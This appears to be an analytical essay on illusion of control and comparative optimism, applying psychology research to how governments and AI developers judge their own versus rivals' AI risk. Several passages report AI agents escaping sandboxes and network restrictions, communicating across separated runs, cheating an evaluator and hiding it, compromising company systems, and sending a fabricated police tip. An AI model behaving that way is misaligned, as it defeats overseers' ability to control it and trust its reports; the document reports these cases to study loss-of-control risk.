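# Illusion of control and self-serving bias in judging one's own and others' risky technology

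## The biases at issue and the judgement to be tested

People tend to see a hazard as smaller when they control it, to expect accidents to happen to somebody else, and to excuse in their own conduct what they would blame in a rival's. Psychologists have studied these tendencies since the 1970s, mostly in students, drivers and gamblers. The same tendencies may shape how companies and governments judge risky technology. For example, a developer or a government may call its own AI systems manageable and a rival's dangerous. That judgement can be biased, but it can also be correct, because some systems are safer than others.

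US President Donald Trump supplied an example in September 2026. On 13 September, he dismissed warnings about AI as "things that won't happen" and said the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Eight days later, he promised to be careful, writing in a post that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to" (quoted in Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

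Trump's two statements are about different questions, although on a quick reading they can be taken to mean that American AI is under control and Chinese AI is the threat. His promise to rein things in is about whether anyone can restrain the technology, while his worry about China is about who comes first in a race. In neither statement did he suggest that Chinese AI would escape its makers. Anyone who calls such a pair of statements biased first needs to specify which bias they mean and exactly what the speaker is claiming.

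### The biases

The illusion of control is expecting one's actions to influence an outcome more than they do. Ellen Langer, the American psychologist who named it, studied it in games of chance. Craps players, for example, tend to throw the dice hard when they need a high number and softly when they need a low one. Perceived control is a wider term for how much influence a person believes they have, whether or not the belief is true. An experienced pilot has a lot of perceived control and is mostly right about it. Feeling in control is therefore no evidence of an illusion until one knows how much the person's actions affect the outcome.

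Comparative optimism is rating one's own risk below that of comparable others. A driver shows it if she thinks she is less likely to crash than other drivers her age. Neil Weinstein's studies of students made this a standard topic of research. The others must be comparable because a sober driver who rates her risk below a drunk driver's is right. Psychologists call a mistaken rating optimism bias, but the mistake is hard to prove for any one person, since some drivers are safer than most.

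Absolute optimism is rating one's own risk below its true level, whatever one thinks of others' risk. Suppose the driver's real chance of a crash this year is 5%. If she estimates it at 2%, she is too optimistic, even if she gives everybody else 2% as well. If she says 8% for herself and 15% for others, she is comparatively optimistic but too pessimistic in absolute terms. The distinction matters for AI because two governments could agree about which of their systems is riskier while both greatly underestimate the risks of the two systems.

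Actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own conduct by circumstances and the same conduct in others by their character. A driver who brakes late blames the wet road, but calls the driver behind him careless for doing the same. The asymmetry also applies to good acts. The same driver might say that he gave to charity because a friend asked, and that his neighbour gave because she is generous.

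Self-serving attribution is crediting oneself for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. For example, a student who passes an exam credits her hard work, but if she fails the next one, she blames unfair questions. Detecting this bias requires comparing how a person explains their own successes and failures, not comparing them with someone else. It is easily confused with actor-observer asymmetry because both predict that people will excuse their own failures, but the two differ in what they predict about successes. If a company's AI goes a year without an accident, self-serving attribution predicts that the company will credit its engineers, while actor-observer asymmetry predicts that it will credit circumstances, perhaps that customers gave the system easy work.

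An illusion of control is a mistake about what one's actions do, optimism is a mistake about how likely harm is, and the two attribution patterns are ways of explaining something that has already happened. A person can have any of these without the others. A gambler may blow on the dice and still expect to lose, and a smoker may think cancer is a matter of fate and still expect to be spared. But in the owner of a risky technology, they could easily support one another. An owner who overrates their own control has a reason to estimate the risk as low, and if they also blame the last accident on bad luck, they have no reason to raise that estimate.

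### Four claims inside one sentence

"Their AI is more dangerous than ours" can mean at least four things:

1. Their system is more likely to fail.
2. Its owner controls it less well.
3. Its owner means harm.
4. We would suffer more from it.

Only the claims about failure and about the owner's ability to direct the technology concern control over it. The claim about harmful intentions is about people. The claim that we would suffer more can be true even if the rival's system is reliable, controllable and intended for good ends, because a lead in AI might give its owner military or economic power over everyone else. Each claim also needs its own evidence. Test results and incident records are evidence about failure, whereas an owner's intentions have to be inferred from past conduct and stated aims.

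Politicians move quickly between these claims. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that AI needs some guardrails so that it "doesn't run away", and also that losing the American edge to China would be a national security threat, according to ABC11. The first remark concerns control. The second concerns what Americans would suffer, and perhaps what Beijing intends, but doesn't compare how well the two countries control their systems.

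China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) is the closest Chinese example to a full pair about control. Li Yang wrote this opinion piece for the state newspaper in reply to a Guardian article that warned Britain against cheap Chinese AI. On Li's account, the Guardian article suggested that American technology comes with safeguards and benign intentions that the Chinese alternatives lack, which combines a claim about control with one about motives. Li responds with a list of American failures: OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, Anthropic's Claude sent a fabricated homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during security testing. Li contrasts these with Chinese developers, who let organisations download and run their models themselves, giving users "greater control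 over sensitive information".

Li names no Chinese incident. The contrast also depends on two meanings of "control". A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own computers has the real advantage of being able to keep its patients' records in the building. But running the model locally gives the hospital little evidence about whether it will stay within its instructions when set to work as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). Li's main conclusion, that scrutiny should not depend on a system's nationality, is still fair.

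Chinese officials seem to worry a good deal about what users and adversaries intend to do with AI. Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI could help humans tear society apart, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times.

A fear of the owner's intentions can be correct even if the belief about control is mistaken. A man may be right that his neighbour would set a dog on him and still be wrong that his own dog never bites. Evidence of the neighbour's malice doesn't show whether the man's own dog bites, though in an argument it often seems to. The two fears about the rival, that it will attack with AI and that it will lose control of it, are also in tension. A hostile government has to be able to direct an AI system to use it as a weapon, so anyone who fears a deliberate Chinese or American attack by AI assumes the attacker has a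 fair amount of control. One can hold both fears, since a system may obey for years and then stop, but they concern different events and call for different defences.

### Loss of control, and why the owner does not settle it

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it slightly more widely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" matters because an operator who stops a system once may fail the next time. The UN General Assembly established the 40-expert panel in 2025. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with the developers' intentions),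 the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

According to Bengio, all three came together in the summer of 2026. The panel describes the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People eventually stopped the agents, so on the strict definition this was more a warning of loss of control than a case of it. The panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control, but it points out that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

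Ownership is not one of Bengio's conditions, but it can affect them, since a careful developer can train its systems better, watch them more closely and leave fewer holes in the environment. So "its owner controls it less well" is sometimes true, but it has to be shown for the particular owner. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a finding by the American firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a system. A paper from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". A couple of cases cannot show which country's systems fail more often, but they do show that systems from either country can get around their restrictions.

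The danger a system poses may depend more on its capability than on whose it is. Thorbecke recounts that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk that American companies were debating. The panel also found that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. If that is right, the leading country has, other things being equal, more to fear from its own systems than from its rival's, so Trump's boast of being ahead of China is a poor reason for calm.

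Owners do have power of another kind. They can dismiss engineers, cut off electricity and send in the police. Trump's confidence in law enforcement depends on this power, and so does the answer that a reporter imagines for Beijing in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which is to pull the plug, black out the internet and haul in those responsible. A government that has this power is not deluded to count on it. But it gives owners control over the AI only if somebody notices the trouble in time and the trouble is still confined to systems they can shut down. The OpenAI agents hid some of what they did and got into another company's systems.

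Some owners of risky technology acknowledge its dangers. Leading American developers warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, the opposite of what an illusion of control would predict, although ABC News, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), also asked what they stood to gain. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Even the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that no winner of the AI race could escape the dangers, in an article by Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the White House announced a channel between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, as SCSP (2026), an American policy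 group, notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, but neither side agreed to slow down.

### The order of the tests

These statements are so mixed that there may be no bias, so it would be a mistake to begin by explaining one. Testing a claim of the form "our AI is safe enough, theirs is the danger" takes five steps, and following them in order saves work.

1. Measure the gap. Ask the same judge how likely the same accident is, over the same period, with each system. The own-other gap is the risk the judge assigns to others' technology minus the risk the judge assigns to their own. With 10% for the rival's system and 2% for one's own, it is 8 percentage points. If there is no gap, there is nothing to explain, and Trump's two statements do not contain one about control.

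2. Test the control. A gap is no error if the owner really can prevent more accidents. The measure of real control is contingency, written ΔP: the probability of an outcome if one acts, minus its probability if one does not. If a system is as likely to halt without the owner's order as with it, ΔP is zero, however confident the owner feels.

3. Look for a double standard, which means judging an identical act differently according to who did it. Swap the names in an incident report and see whether the verdict changes.

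4. Weigh other explanations. The judge may know more about one system than the other, may have a good reason to fear the rival's intentions, or may not believe what they say in public.

5. Correct the judgement, by as much as the evidence from the earlier steps supports. This has to come last, because correcting a judgement that was sound makes it worse.

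## Measuring whether people rate their own risk below that of others

Researchers commonly use two kinds of measure to find out whether people think a misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others. Direct measures ask a single question, such as "Compared with other people of your age and sex, how likely are you to crash your car?" Respondents usually answer on a scale from -3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), where 0 means the same chance. Indirect measures, such as the own-other gap, use two questions, one about the respondent's own chance and one about the average person's, and the researcher subtracts the first answer from the second.

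The direct question is quick, and it suits people who are not used to putting numbers on risks. But it doesn't show where a difference comes from. An answer of -2 could mean that the driver thinks she is very safe, or that she thinks everybody else drives badly. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (2001), separated these explanations in data from a couple of experiments on mood. Students in a happy mood showed more optimism than students in a neutral one, but only because they gave the average student a higher risk. On a direct scale, the happy students would have looked more complacent, even though the two groups' estimates of their own risk barely differed.

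The question format also seems to affect how much optimism a study finds. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite evidence that direct questions produce more apparent optimism than indirect ones, and that scales with few options produce more than scales with many. The number of options shouldn't change what people believe about their risk of a crash, so some of the effect may come from the questionnaire.

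### Weinstein's students

Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) set the pattern for hundreds of later studies. He asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. The events included good ones, such as owning a home or living past 80, and bad ones, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Without such a tendency, differences that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

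Nobody knew the students' real risks, but Weinstein could detect an error without them. Any one student might have been right to rate her risk below average, perhaps because she didn't smoke. Across the whole class, however, differences from the average must cancel out, because some people can be below it only if others are above it. A mean answer other than zero therefore shows that the class as a whole was wrong, without identifying which students misjudged their risk.

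The obvious explanation for why people rate their own risk below that of others is that it is pleasant to think one will be spared. *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* (Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) describes some evidence for this, such as the finding that students who thought divorce especially stressful were less likely to expect their own marriages to end in one. But it also describes an experiment in which researchers told people, falsely, that the average person's risk of various misfortunes was half its real level. The participants lowered their estimates of their own risk, which is consistent with wishful thinking, but still placed themselves above the false average. Weinstein (1982) also doubted the explanation, noting that the students in his earlier study had been no more optimistic about grave misfortunes than about minor ones, which is odd if optimism is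 a defence against fear.

Another explanation is that people know more about themselves than about others. A driver knows that she wears a seat belt and never drives tired, and may forget that plenty of other drivers do the same. Psychologists call this egocentrism: people think mostly about their own chances even when asked to compare them with other people's. Weinstein and a colleague found that students became less optimistic when they had to take the perspective of a typical student, which fits this account.

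Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (2004), tested the prediction that people who think mainly about their own chances will feel less likely than average to experience rare events and more likely than average to experience common ones, whether the events are good or bad. They asked 50 students about 28 events and found this pattern in 27. On a seven-point scale, the students' direct ratings averaged 0.45 points above the midpoint for common events and 1.06 below it for rare ones. Whether they wanted the event to happen mattered much less. This casts doubt on Weinstein's result. Many of his good events were common and his bad ones were mostly rare, so his students could have looked optimistic without any wishful thinking.

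Motive still played some part. When Kruger and Burrus used the indirect measure on the same students, the students were again optimistic, rating their own prospects as better than the average classmate's for both good and bad events. Rating the classmate separately had presumably made them think about the classmate, but some optimism remained.

A third explanation is that "the average person" is too vague. When asked about other drivers, people may picture a reckless one. *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* discusses 1986 experiments by Perloff and Fetzer in which optimism shrank greatly when participants compared themselves with a specific person instead of the average peer. A developer might therefore rate "other AI companies" worse than any rival it had to name.

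### How accurate people can look biased

All three explanations assume that people are making a mistake. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note*, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that people who make no mistake can produce the same results.

Suppose a disease will strike 10 people out of 100, and all 100 know their fate. The average risk is 10%. The 90 who will escape have a risk of zero, which is 10 percentage points below the average, and the 10 who will fall ill have a risk of 100%, which is 90 points above it. These differences cancel out, as Weinstein's logic requires:

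(90 × -10 + 10 × 90) / 100 = 0

Now give everybody the scale from -3 to +3. The 90 answer -1, a modest way of saying that they are less at risk than average. The 10 answer +3, the highest number available. The mean is then:

(90 × -1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = -0.6

A researcher would report optimism in a group of people who know exactly what will happen to them. The answers would average zero only if the 10 answered +9, but the scale stops at +3. If the 90 answered -3 instead of -1, the mean would fall to -2.4.

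People don't know whether they will get a disease, but Harris and Hahn showed that the problem remains if they know something that distinguishes them from the average, such as a family history of the disease. Control over a risk can also give people such knowledge. For example, a non-smoker is right to think her risk of lung cancer is lower than the average in a population that includes smokers.

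Counting the people who rate their own risk below that of others doesn't show whether they are biased. In *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, a study of the first wave of the pandemic in Europe, their share ranged from 49% in Switzerland to 63% in Italy. Those figures may reflect bias, but in the example above, 90% of people are correct to rate their own risk as below average.

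Harris and Hahn identified two further problems that can arise even without a limited scale. One is that small samples tend to contain too few of the unlucky minority. In a random sample of 20 people from the population above, the expected number who will fall ill is two. The chance of getting fewer than two is about 39%, against 32% for more than two, so somewhat more studies will look optimistic than pessimistic. This seems the weakest part of the critique. On an unlimited scale, occasional samples with many unlucky people would offset the others, so undersampling alone should not bias the average of a large literature.

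People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, which can distort the indirect measure. Suppose again that the true average risk is 10%, but everybody believes it is 20%. Each person also has a test result, which is positive for 80% of those who will fall ill and 20% of those who won't. If people use Bayes' theorem to combine their result with the believed average, they will estimate their own risk at about 6% after a negative result and 50% after a positive one. Since 74% of people test negative and 26% test positive, these estimates average about 17%. That is below the 20% they assign to the average person, so they look comparatively optimistic, but it is well above the true 10%, so they are too pessimistic in absolute terms. Their only error was an unmotivated overestimate of how common the disease is.

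Unlike wishful thinking, this critique predicts that people will look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will not experience those either. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* with 102 female students at Cardiff University and a list of 40 events. They took most of the events from Weinstein but made some of the good ones rarer. On a scale from -5 to +5, the students averaged -0.32 for the bad events, the traditional sign of optimism, and -0.46 for the good events. They thought themselves less likely than the average student to marry a millionaire, to start on a salary above £40,000 or to gain national recognition in their profession. The students' estimates of how common the events were explained 58% of the variation between events, and how much they wanted the events explained no additional variation. In a follow-up,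 84 students averaged +0.46 for seven common misfortunes, which means they rated themselves more at risk than others.

Egocentrism predicts the same pattern, and Harris and colleagues accept that their results cannot distinguish it from the statistical explanation. The choice between them makes little difference when interpreting a direct scale, because both explanations predict a negative score for a rare accident even from people who have no wish to flatter themselves. Serious AI accidents are probably rare enough for this to matter.

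### The replies, and some cleaner experiments

James Shepperd, Weinstein and two colleagues replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argued that the criticisms apply mainly to optimism that researchers infer from a group's comparisons with others, and that even there the criticisms are "not nearly as problematic as they might seem". Other kinds, such as absolute optimism, do not depend on such comparisons.

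Harris and colleagues accepted the distinction but replied that the great majority of optimism research concerns the kind they had criticised. They also think that researchers have overstated the evidence for the other kinds. Their main answer was four experiments in which the real probability was the same for everybody, so the statistical problems could not arise.

In one experiment, 95 students looked at a grid of black and white squares representing hospital beds. The black ones were contaminated with an often fatal virus. Half the students estimated their own chance of getting a contaminated bed, and half estimated the chance for Sarah, another student at their university. The students rated their own risk slightly higher than Sarah's, though the difference could easily have been chance. Depending on the number of black squares, the data were 6 to 11 times more likely if there was no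 optimism than if there was some.

In two other experiments, people on a London campus received a real £5 note, which they would lose if they drew a red counter from a bag. Other participants judged the same game for another player. Neither experiment found that people expected to be luckier than somebody else. In the second, people who could lose their own money gave higher estimates of the chance of losing than those judging another player.

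These are good experiments, but they removed much of what might make people optimistic in ordinary life. The beds and counters involved pure chance, which left no room for the feeling of control that often goes with lower estimates of one's own risk. The participants also received all the relevant information. Outside the laboratory, people have to look for it, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people may search in a biased way. This is a serious limit when the experiments are applied to a technology company, which decides which tests to run and when to stop.

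Other researchers have looked for bias in how people respond to information. In an experiment by Sharot, Korn and Dolan, participants estimated their own risk of various misfortunes, saw how common each one really was and then estimated again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, explain why this result is also open to question. Suppose John thinks the average person has a 25% chance of a heart attack and puts his own at 35% because of his family history. He then learns that the average is 30%. The experimenter counts this as good news because it is below 35%, but for John it is bad news because the average is higher than he thought. Kuzmanovic and a colleague therefore asked people beforehand what they took the average to be, and still found that good news moved them more. This method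 yields a score for each person, which avoids the problem of judging a whole group at once, and it provides perhaps the best evidence that some of the optimism is real.

Absolute optimism is hard to measure, even with real figures. Greenwood, in *Why Everyone Thinks They're Safer Than Average*, describes a study of people in Iowa who thought themselves safer from tornadoes than others, yet put their own chance of being affected in the future at a bit over 1 in 10. That estimate seems pessimistic compared with the chance of a tornado striking their area in a given year, which was less than 1%, but it may have been roughly right over a longer period. At half a percent a year, the chance of at least one strike in thirty years is about 14%.

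The critique largely holds for the direct scale. It is still unclear how much real optimism remains when researchers measure it properly. Kruger and Burrus's indirect ratings and the experiments on good and bad news suggest some does, but the experiments with beds and counters found none.

### Five developers who cannot all be right

Suppose five AI developers each estimate the chance of a serious accident with their own system over the next year at 5%, and with each of the other four systems at 15%. Every developer has an own-other gap of 10 percentage points. No two of them can both be completely right, because each puts the risk of its own system at 5% while the other puts it at 15%.

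One can also calculate the group's average error. A developer's true gap is the average of the other four developers' risks minus its own. The five true gaps add up to zero, whatever the real risks are, because each developer's risk is subtracted once and a quarter of it is added four times. The five reported gaps average 10 points, so the developers overstated the difference by 10 points on average.

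That calculation does not show whose ratings are wrong, or even whether the developers are too optimistic about themselves. Several different states of the world fit the same answers:

| True risk of an accident | Ratings of one's own system | Ratings of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for all five | All correct | All too high |
| 15% for all five | All too low | All correct |
| 5% for one, 15% for four | Correct for the safest developer, too low for the rest | Correct, except that four developers overrate the risk of the safest |
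| 30% for all five | All too low | All too low |

If the true risk is 5% for all five developers, none of them is complacent. Each has perhaps read its own test results and can only guess at the others', so sharing results could correct their overestimates of each other's risk. If the true risk is 30% for all five, sharing might remove the gap between how they rate themselves and how they rate others, but leave a much larger error in place. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found that in the few studies that compared estimates with actual risks, the error came more from overrating other people's risk than from underrating one's own. Those studies concerned ordinary personal risks, so they are only weak evidence that the same is true of developers.

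The example avoids several of the problems with Weinstein's method. The developers give percentages, so their answers aren't limited by the ends of a rating scale. They rate the same accident over the same year, for particular companies instead of a vague average. All five take part, so an unrepresentative sample can't skew the result. If only one had given ratings, the gap between its rating of itself and its ratings of the others would be no evidence of bias, because it might be the safest of the five.

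In an actual test, the researcher should also ask developers how common such accidents are in general, since overestimating this can create a gap between their ratings of their own risk and others' without any self-flattery. It would also help to ask about a rare but welcome event, such as a major scientific discovery by each system. If a developer rates its own chances of that below its rivals' too, it may just be responding to rarity.

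The researcher also has to find out whether developers believe the estimates they give. Simmons and Massey (2012) point out that people may make optimistic forecasts about things they control to motivate themselves. A company's estimate of 5% could be a target for its engineers or a figure for its investors. Anonymous answers from staff would be better evidence of what developers believe than a press release.

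Developers may not always rate their own system as safer than others. Moore and Healy found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that people tend to think they did better than others on easy tasks and worse than others on hard ones, even though they also overestimated their own performance on the hard tasks. Engineers who find it very hard to make an AI system safe could therefore rate their own safety work below their rivals' and still overestimate how good it is.

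### Surveys of the people who use AI

In three recent studies, people compared themselves with others on questions about AI. The studies cover people who use AI or may lose work to it, but not those who build it. They also don't measure whether people trust their own country's systems more than foreign ones.

The broadest measurement comes from a representative survey of Poles, described in Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*. Respondents thought AI was least threatening to themselves and those close to them, more threatening to someone in their city, even more so to a Polish citizen, and most threatening to a person somewhere in the world. Women saw more risk overall than men, but the pattern was the same for both and varied little with age, education or professional status. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at SWPS University, takes this stability as a sign that the pattern is a general way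 of coping with uncertainty and does not reflect people's particular circumstances.

That may be right, although only part of the pattern has to be a mistake. A representative group of Poles cannot on average be safer than the average Pole, so the difference between oneself and a citizen is suspicious. But the difference between a citizen and a person in the world could be accurate, because AI might really do more harm in other countries. Some respondents may also have taken "someone in your city" to mean anyone at all in the city, and AI is more likely to harm at least one person in Warsaw than a particular resident.

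*I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 people in the United States about ChatGPT. Respondents tended to expect more benefit from it for themselves than for others. They also thought they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. This perceived gap in competence was associated with how much people thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not with how much they actually knew, which does not fit well with the explanation that people rate themselves highly because they are better informed. Those who saw the largest gap were also less inclined to support government regulation of ChatGPT and more inclined to support teaching people how to use it. The survey cannot show that feeling competent caused those opinions, because people who dislike regulation for other reasons may also be more confident.

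*Other People's Problems*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports surveys of people in the music industry about the threat of AI to their own jobs and to others' jobs in the creative industry, and of undergraduates about the threat to their own and their peers' academic skills. The researchers expected both groups to see less risk for themselves, a pattern they tentatively call "comparative AI optimism". Early results leaned that way, but they were still collecting data. Even a clear difference among the musicians might not show bias. Someone who earns a living from concerts may have good reason to feel safer than a colleague who writes background music for advertisements, and if more concert performers than composers answer the survey, their accurate answers will look like optimism.

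## Testing whether the claimed control is real

A developer may rate its own system as safer than a rival's because it really does have more control. The test of that is contingency:

ΔP = P(outcome if one acts) - P(outcome if one does not)

A ΔP of 1 is complete control and 0 is none. At -1, the outcome always happens unless one acts. A table in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* (Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues, 2015) gives figures for a case of no control. Suppose a woman has 40 chances to press a button and presses it on 20 of them. A light comes on after 15 of the 20 presses, and also on 15 of the 20 occasions when she leaves the button alone:

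ΔP = 15/20 - 15/20 = 0.75 - 0.75 = 0

The light comes on three times out of four when she presses, so she may well feel that she can control it, but pressing makes no difference.

### Buttons and lights

Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, tested whether people can judge how much control they have over an outcome. In one version of their first experiment, telephone company employees chose between two buttons on each of 60 trials and tried to make a "score" light appear as often as possible. They then rated their control from 0 to 100. The experimenters warned everyone that the right answer might be zero. The measure of actual control is ΔP, the difference between the chances of the light after each button.

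| Chance of the light after one button | Chance after the other | ΔP | Median rating of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 55 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 55 |

People gave their highest ratings of control to a light they could not influence. Only ten people played this version, but across all participants and problems in the experiment, ratings rose with the number of successes (a correlation of 0.70) and had no clear relation to real control.

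Poor memory doesn't explain the result, because people who kept written records did no better. Pride doesn't explain it either, because spectators who only watched someone else play made the same mistake. In a later experiment, people saw only a summary table of results. They gave a median rating of 77 to a case with 48 successes and a ΔP of zero, and 50 to a case with 40 successes and a ΔP of 0.7.

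Perhaps people took "control" to mean getting what they wanted. Jenkins and Ward checked this by also asking people how much better they could do than someone who chose by flipping a coin. The answers were erratic and unrelated to the real ΔP. Many people seemed to assume that without control there would be no successes. That assumption is sensible for chairs, which seldom move unless somebody pushes them, but not for a light that often comes on by itself.

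Another version had no score. Before each trial, participants named which of two symbols they were trying to produce. When one symbol appeared about 87% of the time regardless of what they did, they tended to choose it. Their chosen symbol appeared on 39 of 60 trials, and their median rating of control was 55. They had become better at predicting the symbol and mistook this for controlling it. A company could make the same mistake if it set out to prevent an accident that was unlikely anyway, then credited its efforts when the accident didn't happen.

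In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button. When a green light came on often whatever they did, students without depression overestimated their control over it, while mildly depressed students judged it more accurately. Two later replications, however, found no link between depressive symptoms and greater realism, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the researchers had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust results.

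The overestimate among everyone else may be smaller than these classic studies suggest. In two experiments by Msetfi and colleagues, a sound played 75% of the time whether or not people pressed a key. On a scale from -100 to 100, the median ratings of control were 3 and 13.5. But some people did feel in control. In the first experiment, the half with the higher ratings averaged 43.

Measured control also depends on what counts as not acting. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes evidence that people without depression overestimated their control only when the light came on often and the pauses between trials were long. During a pause, nobody can press the button and the light stays off. If the woman with the button counts 40 such moments as another 40 occasions when she did not press, she has 15 lights in 20 presses and 15 lights in 60 occasions without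 a press, so ΔP is 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5. By that count, she is right to think she has some control.

### Lottery tickets and lucky starts

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, attributed the illusion to habits people carry over from tasks that need skill. Choosing carefully, practising and knowing the materials all help in chess, so they may also raise confidence in a lottery, where they are useless. In one of her six studies, people cut cards against a nervous or a confident opponent, whose manner could not affect the cards.

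Langer's best-known study was a lottery in an office. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, recount that workers bought $1 tickets with pictures of football players on them. 27 workers picked their own ticket, and the experimenter gave tickets to the other 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their own asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others. In another study, people learned their three lottery numbers either one at a time over successive days or all at once. They could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Of those who learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

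Langer and Jane Roth then looked at the order of wins and losses. People predicted 30 coin tosses, and those whose successes came mostly at the start later gave higher estimates of how many they had got right, how many they would get right in the next 100 and how good they were at the task. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro point out in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (2013) that none of these estimates directly measures perceived control, and that the first depends partly on memory. Three later studies also found more perceived control after early wins, but another found more after late wins, as did Ejova and colleagues when 334 people played a football betting game with 8 wins in 48 rounds. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that an online replication of Langer and Roth succeeded, with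 a smaller effect than expected. A lucky start may therefore inflate confidence, but it isn't clear that early success matters more than recent success.

In 1998, Suzanne Thompson and two colleagues proposed a more general mechanism, the control heuristic, in which people judge their control by whether they intended an outcome and whether they saw it follow from what they did. This usually works, because someone who wants light and flips a switch has generally caused the light. But the heuristic leaves out how often the outcome occurs when the person does nothing, which is one of the two probabilities that ΔP compares. It could explain why frequent success is so persuasive in the button experiments, since each success is another case of wanting the light, pressing the button and seeing the light come on. It could also explain the appeal of the "stopper" buttons on some slot machines. Clark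 and Wohl note that the machine determines the result when the reel starts to spin, yet many gamblers who press the stopper and win feel strongly that they caused the win.

People can make such mistakes without acting themselves. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* cites work in which people came to believe in a fake medicine just by seeing or hearing that someone had taken it and felt better. Like the mistakes of Jenkins and Ward's spectators, this suggests that an outside inspector who sees only a safeguard and a string of good results could be as wrong about the safeguard as the company that built it.

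### Does choosing create the illusion?

The 2013 meta-analysis *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* found an average effect of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which is moderate to large by the usual conventions. But the experiments measured very different things, such as the price people asked for a ticket and whether they thought it would win, so the underlying phenomena may also differ.

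In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) examined this question in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They suggested that workers in Langer's lottery who picked their ticket may have asked more for it because they liked the player on it, or because they imagined how much they would regret selling it if it won. Neither reason requires believing that the ticket had better odds.

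Their own experiments measured such beliefs more directly. In one, people received 50 cents and bet as much of it as they liked on a number from one to six. Those who chose their number and those who got a random one both bet 21 cents on average. Another experiment checked that bets could reveal a feeling of control. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, both groups bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so choosing really helped, choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

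An effect did appear in some experiments that asked for probabilities. When a prize was in one of three identical boxes, people who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while people assigned a box at random gave theirs 32.1%. This small difference can arise even if choosing a box doesn't change anyone's beliefs about where the prize is, so it may not reflect an illusion of control.

Suppose 30 people out of 100 believe from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The remaining 70 correctly give each box a third. If everyone chooses, the 30 take the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is:

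0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 33.3% = 38.3%

If a computer assigns the boxes at random, only a third of the 30 will get the middle one. The 30 people's estimates then average 33.3%, as do the whole group's. Choosers look 5 percentage points more optimistic because those who had a favourite could take it.

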